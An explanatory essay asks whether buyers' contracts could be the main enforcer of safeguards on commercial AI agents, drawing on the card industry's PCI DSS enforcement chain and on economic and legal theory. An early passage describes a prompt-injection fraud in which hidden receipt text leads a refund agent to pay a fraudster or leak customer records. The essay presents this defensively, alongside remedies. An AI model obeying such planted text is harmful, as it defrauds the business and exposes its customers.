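# Private contracts as the main enforcer of safety controls on commercial AI agents

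## AI agents, their safeguards and the card industry's precedent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through other systems, such as sending payments or changing records, with limited human direction. An online retailer might buy one to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's returns policy and, if the request qualifies, instructs the payment processor to return the money. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent, and the buyer is the organisation that pays for it and uses it. A safeguard is a control that limits or detects harmful actions by the agent. Buyers can demand safeguards in their contracts with vendors, much as Visa, Mastercard and other card networks have since 2004 required merchants to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Legislators have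 so far imposed few duties on the makers and users of ordinary commercial agents, so it matters in practice whether such contracts could be the main force that makes vendors adopt safeguards and keep them.

### What can go wrong with a refund agent

Losses can also occur without an attacker. The agent may misread the policy and give refunds after the returns window has closed, or refuse them to customers who are entitled to them. Human clerks make the same mistakes, but a clerk handles perhaps fifty requests a day, while an agent may handle several thousand and repeat the same misreading in all of them.

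Prompt injection is hostile text that an agent mistakes for instructions. The language model inside the agent receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are authorized instructions. A fraudster can attach a receipt with white text on a white background stating that a supervisor has approved a full refund to a new bank account. If the model treats that text as an instruction, the agent sends the money using its own valid credentials, so the fraudster doesn't have to break into any system. The possible damage depends on what else those credentials give access to. If whoever installed the agent gave it access to the whole customer database to avoid setting up narrower permissions, a similar hidden line could make it send out customer records.

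Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, link the unpredictability of agents to the fact that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. The agent revises its plan as information comes in and may recruit other AI systems to help. Citing earlier work, they add that an agent's behaviour can drift as its interactions accumulate. A test that the retailer ran before buying the agent may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves six months later.

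Restricted permissions are the most direct remedy for the hidden-text fraud. If the payment system accepts refunds only to the card that paid, and only up to the price of the order, the money cannot reach the new account even when the model follows the hidden text. Spending limits reduce the remaining risk. With a cap of $200 on each refund and $10,000 on each day's total, the retailer can lose at most $10,000 a day without human review. Requests that exceed a cap go to an employee for approval, but Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may stop exercising judgment and approve whatever the AI suggests.

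Without a record of each message, lookup and payment, the retailer cannot reconstruct a fraud or notice a pattern, though logging alone prevents nothing. Asking the agent afterwards cannot replace these records, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that, as Reed and colleagues note, has no necessary connection with the truth. Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to trick the agent, can expose weaknesses before criminals find them, provided it is repeated after each significant update.

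All of this takes money or time, and a buyer sees little of it in a sales demonstration. The buyer is also unlikely to know what to ask for. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from the developer, which trains the model, through one or more deployers, which adapt it, to the user and then the recipient, who experiences the result without having had any part in it. In the refund case, the vendor is a deployer, the retailer is the user and the shopper is the recipient. (The EU's AI Act and Colorado's statute use "deployer" for the business that puts the system to work, which here means the buyer.) Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and users who know their own business may be unaware of those failures. Some risks appear only when components from several suppliers interact, so nobody in the chain knows of them beforehand.

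Reed and colleagues conclude from this that the firm using the AI should remain primarily responsible, with regulation also reaching the suppliers who shape the risk. Their argument also implies that a contract may fail to make a vendor disclose what it knows. They think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason vendors withhold this knowledge, and a vendor can plead confidentiality against a customer as readily as against anyone else. A disclosure clause also cannot produce knowledge that the vendor lacks.

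### Public law in December 2026

The European Union has the most extensive statute, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and transparency rules since 2 August 2026. The heavier duties on high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I. EU legislators postponed both dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, delays in technical standards and in national governance and assessment frameworks had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Annex III covers AI in fields including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement,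 as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A shop's refund agent must not pass itself off as human, but it resembles none of these uses, so the high-risk rules will probably not cover it even in 2028.

The US Congress has passed no law that sets safeguards for commercial AI agents. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had grown more willing to regulate AI development but might not move quickly. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks a "minimally burdensome" national framework and aims to curb state AI laws, partly through a litigation task force. *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (Skadden, 2025) predicted prolonged litigation and uncertainty for businesses.

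Federal agencies have offered advice, not rules. In spring 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), joined the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing guidance on adopting agents. The agencies recommend building in security controls from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Under a programme described in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. A vendor breaks no law by ignoring this advice, but a buyer could make the advice binding by writing it into the vendor's contract.

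States were still regulating AI more and more six months after the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But they have focused mostly on chatbots, children and high-risk uses, the advocacy group Engine reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). New York's Senate passed a bill that would require independent audits of high-risk systems and sent it to the Assembly in June.

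Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI act in May, before that act took effect, with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) limits the new duties to systems that materially influence decisions about a person's education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. Refunds for shoes or headphones are not covered. Developers must document a system's known limitations and tell deployers about material updates. Deployers must notify consumers and, after an adverse decision, offer human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the legislature dropped the earlier duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000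 per violation. The law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* does apply to the refund agent. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so it covers both the vendor and the retailer. Either can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that the other shares the fault. The older duty to take ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described in its analysis of the bill, still applies. These rules strengthen an injured customer's case without specifying which safeguards a vendor must install. They also give companies a reason to agree in advance who will pay, so the law firm Baker Botts advises in-house lawyers to investigate their vendors and allocate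 responsibility clearly in contracts.

Buyers in regulated industries have more legal duties than a shop does. A British bank that bought the same agent would answer to financial regulators for the agent's behaviour, and any firm handling personal data must comply with data protection law. Reed and colleagues doubt that these regimes will work well for agents, because the rules depend on people inside the regulated firm being able to foresee and control what its systems do. They quote a similar concern from a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, that it may be hard to identify a responsible party once firms delegate decisions to AI.

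### The card industry's precedent

Card payments show how a security standard can spread with very little legislation behind it. When a customer pays a merchant by card, the customer's bank is the issuer, the merchant's bank is the acquirer, and the card network sets the rules for payments between them. The industry's security standard, PCI DSS, consists of twelve groups of requirements for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data, covering areas such as encryption, access to systems, logging and regular testing. Governments do not regulate the standard, but according to Manatt's *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, every company in the world that accepts cards must follow it or risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. The card networks impose this duty on banks by contract, and the banks impose it on merchants in the same way.

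Agent safeguards raise a similar problem because they are technical and change with the technology, vendors sell across borders, and statutes are late or narrow. People who want contracts to enforce these safeguards therefore understandably cite PCI DSS. But Manatt describes only what merchants are obliged to do, and many merchants could neglect that obligation even though it covers all of them. The bargaining positions also differ. A card network writes one set of rules for everybody, and few shops can realistically refuse cards. A retailer looking for a refund agent is a single customer trying to impose terms on a supplier that may be much larger and may have its own standard contract.

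### What a main enforcer would have to do

Calling contracts the main enforcer means that most of the pressure to adopt and keep safeguards comes from contract terms rather than from statutes or regulators. This claim is much stronger than saying that contracts are useful. When a statute creates a duty and the parties write it into their agreement with some practical detail, the contract supplements the law, and the vendor would face much the same pressure without the clause.

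One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine removing each source of pressure in turn. Suppose no law requires a vendor to cap refunds at $200, but the vendor keeps the cap because several large retailers would otherwise cancel. The contract is then the main enforcer, and the vendor may well drop the cap if the clause is removed. In California, a retailer may insist on the same cap because it fears a lawsuit. The clause still constrains the vendor day to day, but it depends partly on liability law and would probably weaken without it. Counting safety clauses in contracts cannot show which situation is more common.

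Any enforcer, public or private, has four tasks:

- Specify the control. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" gives an inspector nothing to inspect. A rule that refunds above $200 need human approval, and that money may go only to the original card, can fail a test.
- Bind the right party. The refund cap might sit in the vendor's code, in settings that the retailer controls or at the payment processor, while the underlying model may come from a developer with whom the retailer has no contract.
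- Verify performance. Somebody has to find out whether the control works on an ordinary Tuesday, after the latest model update, as well as on the day of the audit.
- Impose a consequence. Leaving the safeguard out has to cost the responsible party more than installing it, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

Weakness in one task can undo good work on the others. If nobody checks compliance with an exact clause, it protects the retailer about as well as a vague one. The same test applies to statutes. Colorado's new law names the responsible parties, requires them to keep compliance records for at least three years and backs this with fines, but the controls it specifies are mostly documents, notices and review after the fact, and none resembles a spending limit. California's rule exposes everyone who developed, modified or used the AI to damages, but it lets the companies choose the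 safeguards and leaves verification to a court after the harm has occurred.

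## How card networks bind merchants through a chain of contracts

In the card industry, different organisations carry out the four tasks of an enforcer. A council founded by the card networks specifies the controls, banks bind the merchants, approved auditors and testing firms verify compliance, and the networks impose the consequences. Contracts connect these organisations, and most of the important terms come from rules that the networks write for banks.

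### From separate programmes to one standard

The networks started with separate security programmes. Visa had its Cardholder Information Security Program (CISP), Mastercard had its Site Data Protection (SDP) Program, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB had their own standards. A shop that accepted several brands of card therefore had to make the same computers meet several sets of rules. In December 2004 the networks issued a common standard, the first version of PCI DSS, and in 2006 the five founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it.

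The Council writes the standard. Each network enforces compliance itself and decides its own penalties, according to *The efficiency and integrity of payment card systems* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2012). The five founders share control of the Council equally. Merchants, banks and payment processors can join as participating organisations, which lets them comment on proposed changes and elect a board of advisers.

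The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2016) has twelve groups of requirements. The first two require firewalls and ban leaving factory passwords in place. The next four cover protecting stored card data, encrypting data sent over public networks, guarding against malware and developing secure software. Another three allow only staff who need card data to see it, require every user to have an identity that the system can check, and require the merchant to control physical access. The last three cover logging, regular testing and a written security policy.

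Each requirement comes with a procedure for testing it, and many leave little room for dispute about whether a merchant has complied. For example, merchants may not keep a card's security code or PIN after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. An auditor can therefore establish a violation by finding such codes in a merchant's database.

Between October 2008 and April 2016, the Council issued six versions of the standard, one of them only to correct small errors. The last requirements of version 4.0 took effect on 31 March 2025. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires merchants to follow the current version, so each revision applies to them without a new contract negotiation. A buyer who copied a fixed list of safeguards into a contract for an AI agent would have to amend the contract whenever the list went out of date.

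Nevada passed the first state law to make PCI DSS compulsory. It took effect in January 2010, about five years after the networks adopted the standard. The law also protected compliant businesses from damages after a breach, unless they had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately, as Cannon and McCormack explain in *The Currency of Progress?*, a late-2009 attack on the networks' fines from the merchants' side.

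### From the network to the service provider

Mastercard contracts with financial institutions, licensing them to issue its cards or handle payments for merchants (Mastercard, 2026). A bank that takes a licence accepts all of Mastercard's rules, which only Mastercard has the right to interpret and enforce. Mastercard can audit the bank at the bank's expense, fine it, and suspend or end its licence. Visa likewise describes its rules as governing the participation of the financial institutions that are its clients.

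The acquirer must then pass the rules on to its merchants. Before signing up a merchant, it must check that the business is genuine and has sufficient safeguards for card data. Mastercard requires the acquirer's agreement with the merchant to contain the substance of the rules that apply to that kind of merchant. An acquirer that submits a merchant's payments without any such agreement risks a charge of up to $2,500 a day for that merchant.

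An acquirer is responsible to Mastercard for a merchant's conduct regardless of what its agreement with the merchant contains, so it gains nothing by leaving a rule out of that agreement. Mastercard justifies this by arguing that the acquirer is in the best position to monitor its merchants' security and insure against a breach. This responsibility gives the acquirer a financial reason to police merchants that Mastercard has never dealt with.

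Merchants normally have no contract with Visa or Mastercard. They promise to follow the networks' rules in their agreement with the acquirer or its processor. Cannon and McCormack quote an agreement from Wells Fargo, a large US bank, in which the merchant agreed to follow all applicable network rules and accepted that the networks or the bank might fine it for poor data security. American Express and Discover, however, typically contract with merchants directly, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Breach Litigation Preparation* (2020).

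Many merchants outsource some of the work to a service provider, such as a company that processes payments or stores card data. The PCI Security Standards Council still holds the merchant responsible for ensuring that the provider protects the data as the standard requires, so in practice the merchant has to write that duty into the provider's contract. Mastercard also makes the acquirer liable for the provider's failures.

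A vendor whose refund agent handled card numbers for a retailer would itself be subject to PCI DSS. The vendor would have to protect the numbers, but none of the twelve groups of requirements would oblige it to cap refunds or send them back to the original card. Without those controls, the agent could misdirect a great deal of money even if it leaked no card data.

### Merchant levels and proof of compliance

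How much proof of compliance a merchant must give depends mainly on how many payments it takes. The levels and maximum fines below are Mastercard's, and the transaction counts include Maestro, its debit brand.

| Level | Transactions a year | Yearly proof of compliance | Maximum fine for the first, second, third and fourth violation in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | On-site audit | $25,000; $50,000; $100,000; $200,000 |
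| 2 | More than 1 million and up to 6 million | Questionnaire, in some cases with an assessor's help | $25,000; $50,000; $100,000; $200,000 |
| 3 | More than 20,000 and up to 1 million, counting online sales only | Questionnaire, which the acquirer reviews | $10,000; $20,000; $40,000; $80,000 |
| 4 | All other merchants | Questionnaire, but no duty to prove compliance to Mastercard | None listed |

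An assessor, a firm the Council has approved to audit compliance on site, usually carries out the Level 1 audit, but a merchant may instead use an employee who holds the Council's certification for internal assessors. In the questionnaire, the merchant reports on its own controls. Most merchants with systems connected to the internet also need a remote scan every quarter, according to Cannon and McCormack. An approved scanning vendor looks for weaknesses from outside. Researchers have since tested how thorough these scans are.

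Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) describes a simpler scale. Visa merged its two lowest levels in April 2024, so its Level 3 now covers every merchant with up to a million transactions a year. A merchant that meets Visa's criteria for one of the top three levels has the same level at Mastercard. A merchant that suffers a breach may move to Level 1, whatever its size, and then has to pay for a full audit.

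Mastercard receives little information about smaller merchants. Acquirers report to it twice a year on each Level 1 and Level 2 merchant, but for lower levels they normally have to show only that they have a programme for managing the risk. The banks themselves must follow PCI DSS or a comparable international standard, but Mastercard doesn't require them to prove that they comply.

Even large merchants can be exempt from proving every year that they comply with the standard, though they must still comply with all of it. A merchant can qualify if, for example, at least 75% of its transactions go through chip-card terminals, or if it uses an approved system that encrypts card data from the terminal onwards. One of its officers must also certify that it stores no security codes or PINs, that Mastercard has not linked it to a breach in the past three years, and that it tests its breach response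 plan every year.

This exemption rewards merchants for adopting technology that makes stolen data harder to use, which may protect cardholders better than another questionnaire. It also means that far more merchants have the contractual duty than are checked for compliance.

### What non-compliance can cost

Mastercard's published schedule bases fines on the number of violations in a calendar year, whereas payment companies often warn merchants of fines between $5,000 and $100,000 a month. Four violations by a Level 1 merchant could cost its acquirer up to $375,000, and four by a Level 3 merchant could cost up to $150,000. These are maximums, and Mastercard can choose not to fine at all, so the schedule does not show what acquirers actually pay.

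The ceilings have also not changed in more than fifteen years. Cannon and McCormack found the same range in Mastercard's July 2009 manual, with $10,000 to $25,000 for a first violation rising to $80,000 to $200,000 for a fourth. Inflation has since made them considerably smaller in real terms.

Visa's ordinary fines are harder to determine, because Visa leaves some details about network security out of its public rules. In 2009, its US rules allowed fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation within twelve months and $100,000 for a second, with fines for later violations at Visa's discretion. Visa now publishes a table of charges from $5,000 to $100,000 per incident, but these apply only when someone fails to report or investigate a suspected breach properly.

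A suspected breach triggers a much more demanding process. Visa must receive a report within three days, and it can then order the merchant to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list within five business days. The investigator must not have worked for the merchant in the previous three years and sends the findings directly to Visa. If the investigation of a large merchant is unfinished after four full months, Visa can charge $10,000 for each further month. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns its clients that the merchant may also have to pay the investigator.

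Card networks can detect a likely breach even if the merchant doesn't report it. When fraud appears on many cards that customers used at the same shop, the pattern suggests a breach there, and Visa lists such patterns among its grounds for ordering an investigation. Cannon and McCormack object that a statistical pattern is weak evidence for a penalty, but it still helps the networks detect harm. Few buyers of AI agents have a way to do this without relying on the supplier's own records.

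If the investigation confirms a breach, Mastercard can charge the acquirer up to $100,000 for each PCI DSS requirement that the merchant violated. If the breach affects at least 50,000 accounts, Mastercard can also collect money for the issuers, which must replace cards and watch the exposed accounts for fraud. It generally calculates this amount by multiplying the number of accounts at risk by a fixed sum, and may then subtract an allowance for cards that were already due for replacement.

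These post-breach charges can be much larger than the routine fines. Mastercard's rate for a replaced card in 2009 was $25, according to Cannon and McCormack. At that rate, replacing 100,000 cards would have cost $2.5 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for a large merchant's first violation. Most of the financial threat therefore depends on whether a breach occurs and is traced to the merchant. A merchant that thinks this unlikely has much less reason to pay for controls.

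Mastercard can reduce or cancel the charges if an assessor confirms that the merchant complied with PCI DSS at the time of the breach and the acquirer meets several other conditions. This gives merchants a reason to stay compliant between audits, since a merchant that passed its last audit but later switched off its logging would not qualify.

The networks' last resort is to stop a merchant from taking their cards. Mastercard lists termination, along with fines, as a possible result of breaking the SDP rules. Acquirers also consult MATCH, Mastercard's database of high-risk merchants, so a merchant that loses one acquirer may struggle to find another. This could force an online retailer to close, which makes termination hard to threaten over a lapse as minor as an unfinished questionnaire.

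### How a fine reaches the merchant

Suppose an online shoe shop takes 3 million Mastercard payments a year, which puts it in Level 2, and fails to complete its annual questionnaire. Mastercard decides to impose the full $25,000 for a first violation. It sends the demand to the shop's acquirer because it has no contract with the shop. If the acquirer does not pay on time, Mastercard can take the money from funds it holds for the acquirer or from payments other banks owe the acquirer.

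The acquirer then invokes the indemnity clause in its agreement with the shop. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. In the Wells Fargo agreement that Cannon and McCormack examined, it covered sums the bank owed the networks because of the merchant's actions. The agreement also let the bank deduct fines from the merchant's card takings before paying them out. If the shop sells $80,000 worth of shoes on the day the acquirer deducts $25,000, it receives $55,000, less the usual fees.

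The acquirer can recover the money without suing, so a shop that considers the fine unjust has to contest it. The shop has no right to ask Mastercard for a review. Only the acquirer can request one, within 30 days and for a fee of up to $500, and the Mastercard executive who receives the request may choose not to act on it. Cannon and McCormack point out that an acquirer that has already recovered the $25,000 has little reason to make the effort. The shop can sue the acquirer, and merchants have tested the limits of these clauses by challenging such deductions in court.

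If the shop missed its deadline because a payment software company failed to supply the necessary records, it can recover the $25,000 from that company only if their contract allows it. The acquirer's agreement protects the acquirer, so the shop has to negotiate similar protection from its own supplier or bear the cost of the supplier's mistake.

Wells Fargo's terms date from 2009, and other acquirers may use different wording, but acquirers still have the same incentive to include an indemnity clause. Mastercard still holds them liable for their merchants' failures and lets them withhold part of a merchant's takings as a reserve, so an acquirer without the clause would accept a risk it could easily pass on to the merchant.

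### Gatekeepers and buyers

The networks can impose all this because merchants have almost no alternative. Only five networks founded the Council, and they share one standard, so a merchant cannot avoid it by dropping Visa and keeping Mastercard. Cannon and McCormack saw no practical alternative to accepting both. New competitors also face what Cheney and colleagues call strong network effects, because shops and shoppers each favor cards that the other already uses. A rival that offered merchants easier security rules would still have to persuade millions of people to carry its card.

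Acquirers can also enforce these contracts more easily because money from card sales passes through them on its way to the merchant. They can deduct what they are owed and pay out the rest, while most parties to a contract have to send an invoice and wait for payment, or go to court.

A card network, however, controls access to a payment system that the merchant needs, rather than buying from the merchant as a customer. Each supplier in the chain requires its customer to follow PCI DSS. Mastercard sells access to the acquirer, the acquirer sells card processing to the merchant, and each can refuse to supply a firm that ignores the standard.

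A retailer that buys a refund agent is the vendor's customer, so it can withhold only its own payments. If the agent costs $2,000 a month and has a $10,000 daily refund cap, it could pay out five times that monthly fee in fraudulent refunds in a single day. The retailer can also cancel, but the vendor would keep its other customers while the retailer had to find, install and test a replacement. A very large buyer, or several buyers with the same demands, would have more influence, but they still couldn't cut off the vendor's income from everyone else.

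Only the contract between merchant and service provider resembles one between a buyer and an AI vendor, because the merchant pays the supplier and has to make it follow the standard. The card networks add their own pressure to the merchant's bargaining power. Mastercard requires service providers to prove their compliance every year through the banks that register them, and it fines those banks for the providers' failures on the same scale as for its largest merchants. It can also remove a provider from its list of compliant companies. The record of PCI DSS therefore provides little evidence of what buyers could achieve alone. An AI company would be in a position closer to Visa's if agent vendors could not replace its model, and so would a payment network that decided which agents could send money through it.

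## Economic and legal theory of private enforcement

A shop that protects card numbers carelessly saves money on security, but if thieves copy the numbers, much of the loss falls on the banks that issued the cards. Economists call a cost that one party's decisions impose on others an externality. MacCarthy describes an extreme case in *Government and Private Sector Roles in Providing Information Security*. Under the card industry's older rules, a payment processor that let hackers into its systems owed nothing for the resulting fraud. Requiring processors to announce breaches would have changed little, because they typically have no retail customers to lose. MacCarthy, who worked for a software trade association when the article appeared in 2012, sees PCI DSS as the industry's own remedy for this externality.

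### When security pays for the merchant

A simple model shows how a contract can change the merchant's decision. Let C be the yearly cost of a set of security controls, and let q0 and q1 be the yearly probability of a breach without and with them. A breach costs the merchant Lm and everybody else Lo, and a contract shifts a share s of that outside loss back to the merchant. A merchant that compares expected costs will invest if

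C < (q0 − q1)(Lm + s·Lo)

Suppose the controls cost $100,000 a year and cut the probability of a breach from 6% to 2%. A breach would cost the merchant $1 million and others $4 million. The controls then prevent an expected loss of $200,000 a year (4% of $5 million), twice what they cost. These numbers and those in the examples below are invented. Whether the merchant buys the controls depends on its contract and its wealth.

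| Contract | Loss the merchant would bear | Merchant's expected yearly saving | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts nothing (s = 0) | $1 million | $40,000 | No |
| Shifts half (s = 0.5) | $3 million | $120,000 | Yes |
| Shifts half, but the merchant can pay at most $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $60,000 | No |

The contract only has to shift part of the loss. In this example, the merchant invests if it expects to bear more than $2.5 million, which happens when s exceeds 37.5%. But s has to be higher if some breaches are never traced to the merchant responsible. If investigators trace only 70% of breaches, a contract that shifts half of the outside loss shifts 35% of it on average. The merchant's expected saving is then $96,000, so it doesn't spend the $100,000.

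A larger post-breach charge would not deter the merchant with only $1.5 million, because the merchant would go bankrupt before paying it in full. A fine for missing controls could work better, since the merchant would pay it from ordinary income before any breach. The expected fine would have to exceed $40,000 a year to close the gap. If the card network caught half of all offenders, it would have to fine each of them more than $80,000. Mastercard's maximum for a large merchant's first violation is $25,000.

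Shifting the entire loss would cause a different problem, because the banks' response to a breach affects its cost. MacCarthy explains that large banks can often put exposed cards on a watch list, while small ones usually replace them immediately. If banks expect to recover every dollar, they may spend more than they need to. A fixed sum per card, which Mastercard generally uses, reduces this risk because a bank that spends more has to pay the difference itself.

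### The case for private rules

Lawyers who study accidents often recommend placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. Epstein and Brown (2008), in *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, doubt that any single party to a card payment fits this description. Criminals can use data stolen from one merchant against others, so security depends on every participant. Epstein and Brown think the participants are better able than any public body to decide what each of them must do, because they have the necessary information and bear the costs of their own mistakes.

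Epstein and Brown also argue that merchants can refuse bad terms. If the rules became too expensive, merchants could encourage customers to pay by cash or cheque. Online shops can't take cash, so the threat is weak coming from them. Epstein and Brown disclosed that they had both consulted for Visa, but described the views as their own.

MacCarthy favors private rules mainly for their speed and flexibility. Minnesota wrote one element of PCI DSS, the ban on storing card security codes, into a statute. MacCarthy objects that businesses may then concentrate on that element and neglect other dangers, such as thieves intercepting the codes in transit. They also have little reason to develop a cheaper or better control if the law will still require the old one. A law requiring AI agents to use today's filters against hidden text in customer messages could have the same effect.

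The Minnesota law also let banks sue for their losses. MacCarthy expected such cases to stall on questions of proof, such as whether the merchant or a processor had lost the data, and whether a particular fraud came from that breach or another. The card networks settle these questions roughly but quickly through their own compensation schemes.

Private rules can also apply across borders more easily than statutes. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system in which governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators whose methods achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose among several and switch. In one example, a facial recognition company can sell its software in Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by hiring a regulator licensed in all three, even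 though each country sets its own targets.

Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at the AI company Anthropic) also expect this market to attract engineers and investors to tools that governments are badly placed to develop, such as automated checks of a bank's transactions. But the system would fail if governments did not supervise the private regulators, which might help clients cheat for fear of losing them. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for errors.

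A regulatory market uses contracts, but they aren't the main enforcer. Companies would buy regulation because a statute required them to, and many would presumably stop if the legislature repealed it. California's new system demands less. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other will require some AI auditors to register from 2029. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the verification scheme as voluntary, so vendors will still need a commercial reason to take part.

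### How markets might govern AI

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) identify four existing practices that could give AI vendors commercial reasons to reduce risk. Insurers can charge more for risky systems, auditors can check suppliers' claims, buyers can set standards for what they purchase, and investors can examine a company's risks before investing. A vendor that reduces its risks should then find it easier to get insurance, customers and capital. As examples of buyers' influence, they cite Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules affect working conditions and product quality at their suppliers.

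They express the value of an AI investment to a company as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

An agent's risk-adjusted value to a company is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it could vary) and λ measures how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a refund agent saves a retailer $300,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and λ is 0.5. The agent's risk-adjusted value is $200,000. If spending limits cost $30,000 a year in staff time and halve the standard deviation, the value rises to $220,000. The retailer would therefore want the limits even though they lower its average return.

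Buyers often lack the information this calculation requires. According to Moreira Tomei and colleagues, uncertainty about AI can make companies too cautious or too willing to take risks. They therefore want developers to disclose standard information, including the results of adversarial tests, so that buyers, insurers and investors can compare systems.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues' examples suggest that markets react strongly after a visible failure. Zoom hired outside security firms when its weaknesses attracted attention during the COVID-19 pandemic, and investors demanded more disclosure from BP after its 2010 oil spill. But BP's $65 billion bill consisted of remediation costs and legal settlements, so the law had created much of the financial risk that worried investors. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they acknowledge that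 E(X) counts the company's own returns but leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately includes it.

### The case against leaving it to contracts

Economists influenced by Ronald Coase argue that parties who can bargain easily will divide a loss efficiently. Levitin (2011) argues in *Private Disordering* that a payment card system has too many participants for this to happen. Instead, the most powerful party writes the rules and often places losses on those least able to leave when costs rise, even if they can do little to prevent fraud.

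In the model, this would be wasteful because if a merchant has already taken every useful precaution, q0 equals q1 and no value of s will make it invest more. The charge only moves money from the merchant to someone else. The same could happen with AI agents. A large vendor could use its standard contract to make a small retailer pay for failures in an AI model the retailer can't change. A large retailer could also make a small vendor pay for damage caused by the retailer's own careless permissions.

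As evidence, Levitin points out that nearly identical payment systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, so some of them are probably inefficient. This doesn't prove which rules are inefficient or that market power is the reason, since fraud and law also vary between countries. Levitin recommends that regulators coordinate security measures through a body that represents everyone in the system, and that they challenge the networks' restrictions on merchants' pricing.

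Competition can also keep companies from adopting a safeguard that would benefit the whole industry. In 2003, according to MacCarthy, US banks could have reduced online fraud by asking customers for a second proof of identity besides a password. But the first bank to add this inconvenience risked losing customers to its rivals, so no bank wanted to go first. Regulators solved this problem in 2005 by declaring passwords alone inadequate for risky transactions, while letting banks choose the alternative.

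A vendor that adds human approval to its refund agent has a similar problem if shoppers and retailers prefer instant refunds. A private standard could solve it by binding all competing vendors, as PCI DSS binds merchants, but a retailer's contract with one vendor binds only that vendor.

Even MacCarthy, who prefers private standards to detailed statutes, doesn't think that contracts alone spread PCI DSS. From 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treated a failure to maintain reasonable security as an unfair business practice, and its complaints closely followed the industry standard. MacCarthy believes that compliance would have spread less widely and more slowly without the FTC's actions. The main evidence is that compliance improved while the FTC was bringing its cases. But Visa also introduced a programme in 2006 that helped banks recover their losses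 after breaches, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the FTC and how much to Visa.

### Harm to people outside the contract

People harmed by a breach often have no contract with the business responsible. They may also be unable to sue for negligence, because many US courts reject such claims when the victim has lost only money, under what is called the economic loss rule. PYMNTS's *PCIDSS and the Legal Framework for Security*, an essay that largely defends private rules, describes how claims by banks whose cards were exposed in a breach at the retailer TJX failed for both reasons. CU Times (2018) reported that banks in a later case had to accept the remedies in the card networks' rules.

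Sharkey (2017), in *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?*, distinguishes parties who could have divided the risk by contract from strangers who could not. Sharkey argues that courts should respect the contracts but allow negligence claims where they are needed to make businesses pay for the harm they cause to third parties. Banks that issue payment cards are hard to classify because they have contracts with the card network but none with the merchant.

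Cardholders are outsiders too, but federal law limits what they can lose when someone uses their card without permission. The issuing bank bears the rest, and the network's rules let it recover some of that from the merchant's side. The card industry's contracts therefore cover much of the public's fraud loss partly because Congress first placed that loss on banks, which belong to the network. The banks have also promised the networks not to charge cardholders for fraud. The contracts do much less about losses that stay with the public. PYMNTS cites an estimate that a victim of identity theft spends between 58 and 231 hours sorting out the consequences, and the post-breach charges don't compensate victims for that time.

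A retailer that buys a refund agent has more reason to pay for safety controls when it bears the losses itself. If a fraudster tricks the agent into paying out $10,000, the retailer loses the money and will gladly pay for a spending limit. If the agent leaks customer records, most of the harm may fall on the customers, although the retailer could lose some of their business. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the retailer keeps the customers' money, so it has no financial reason to pay for a correction apart from complaints and damage to its reputation.

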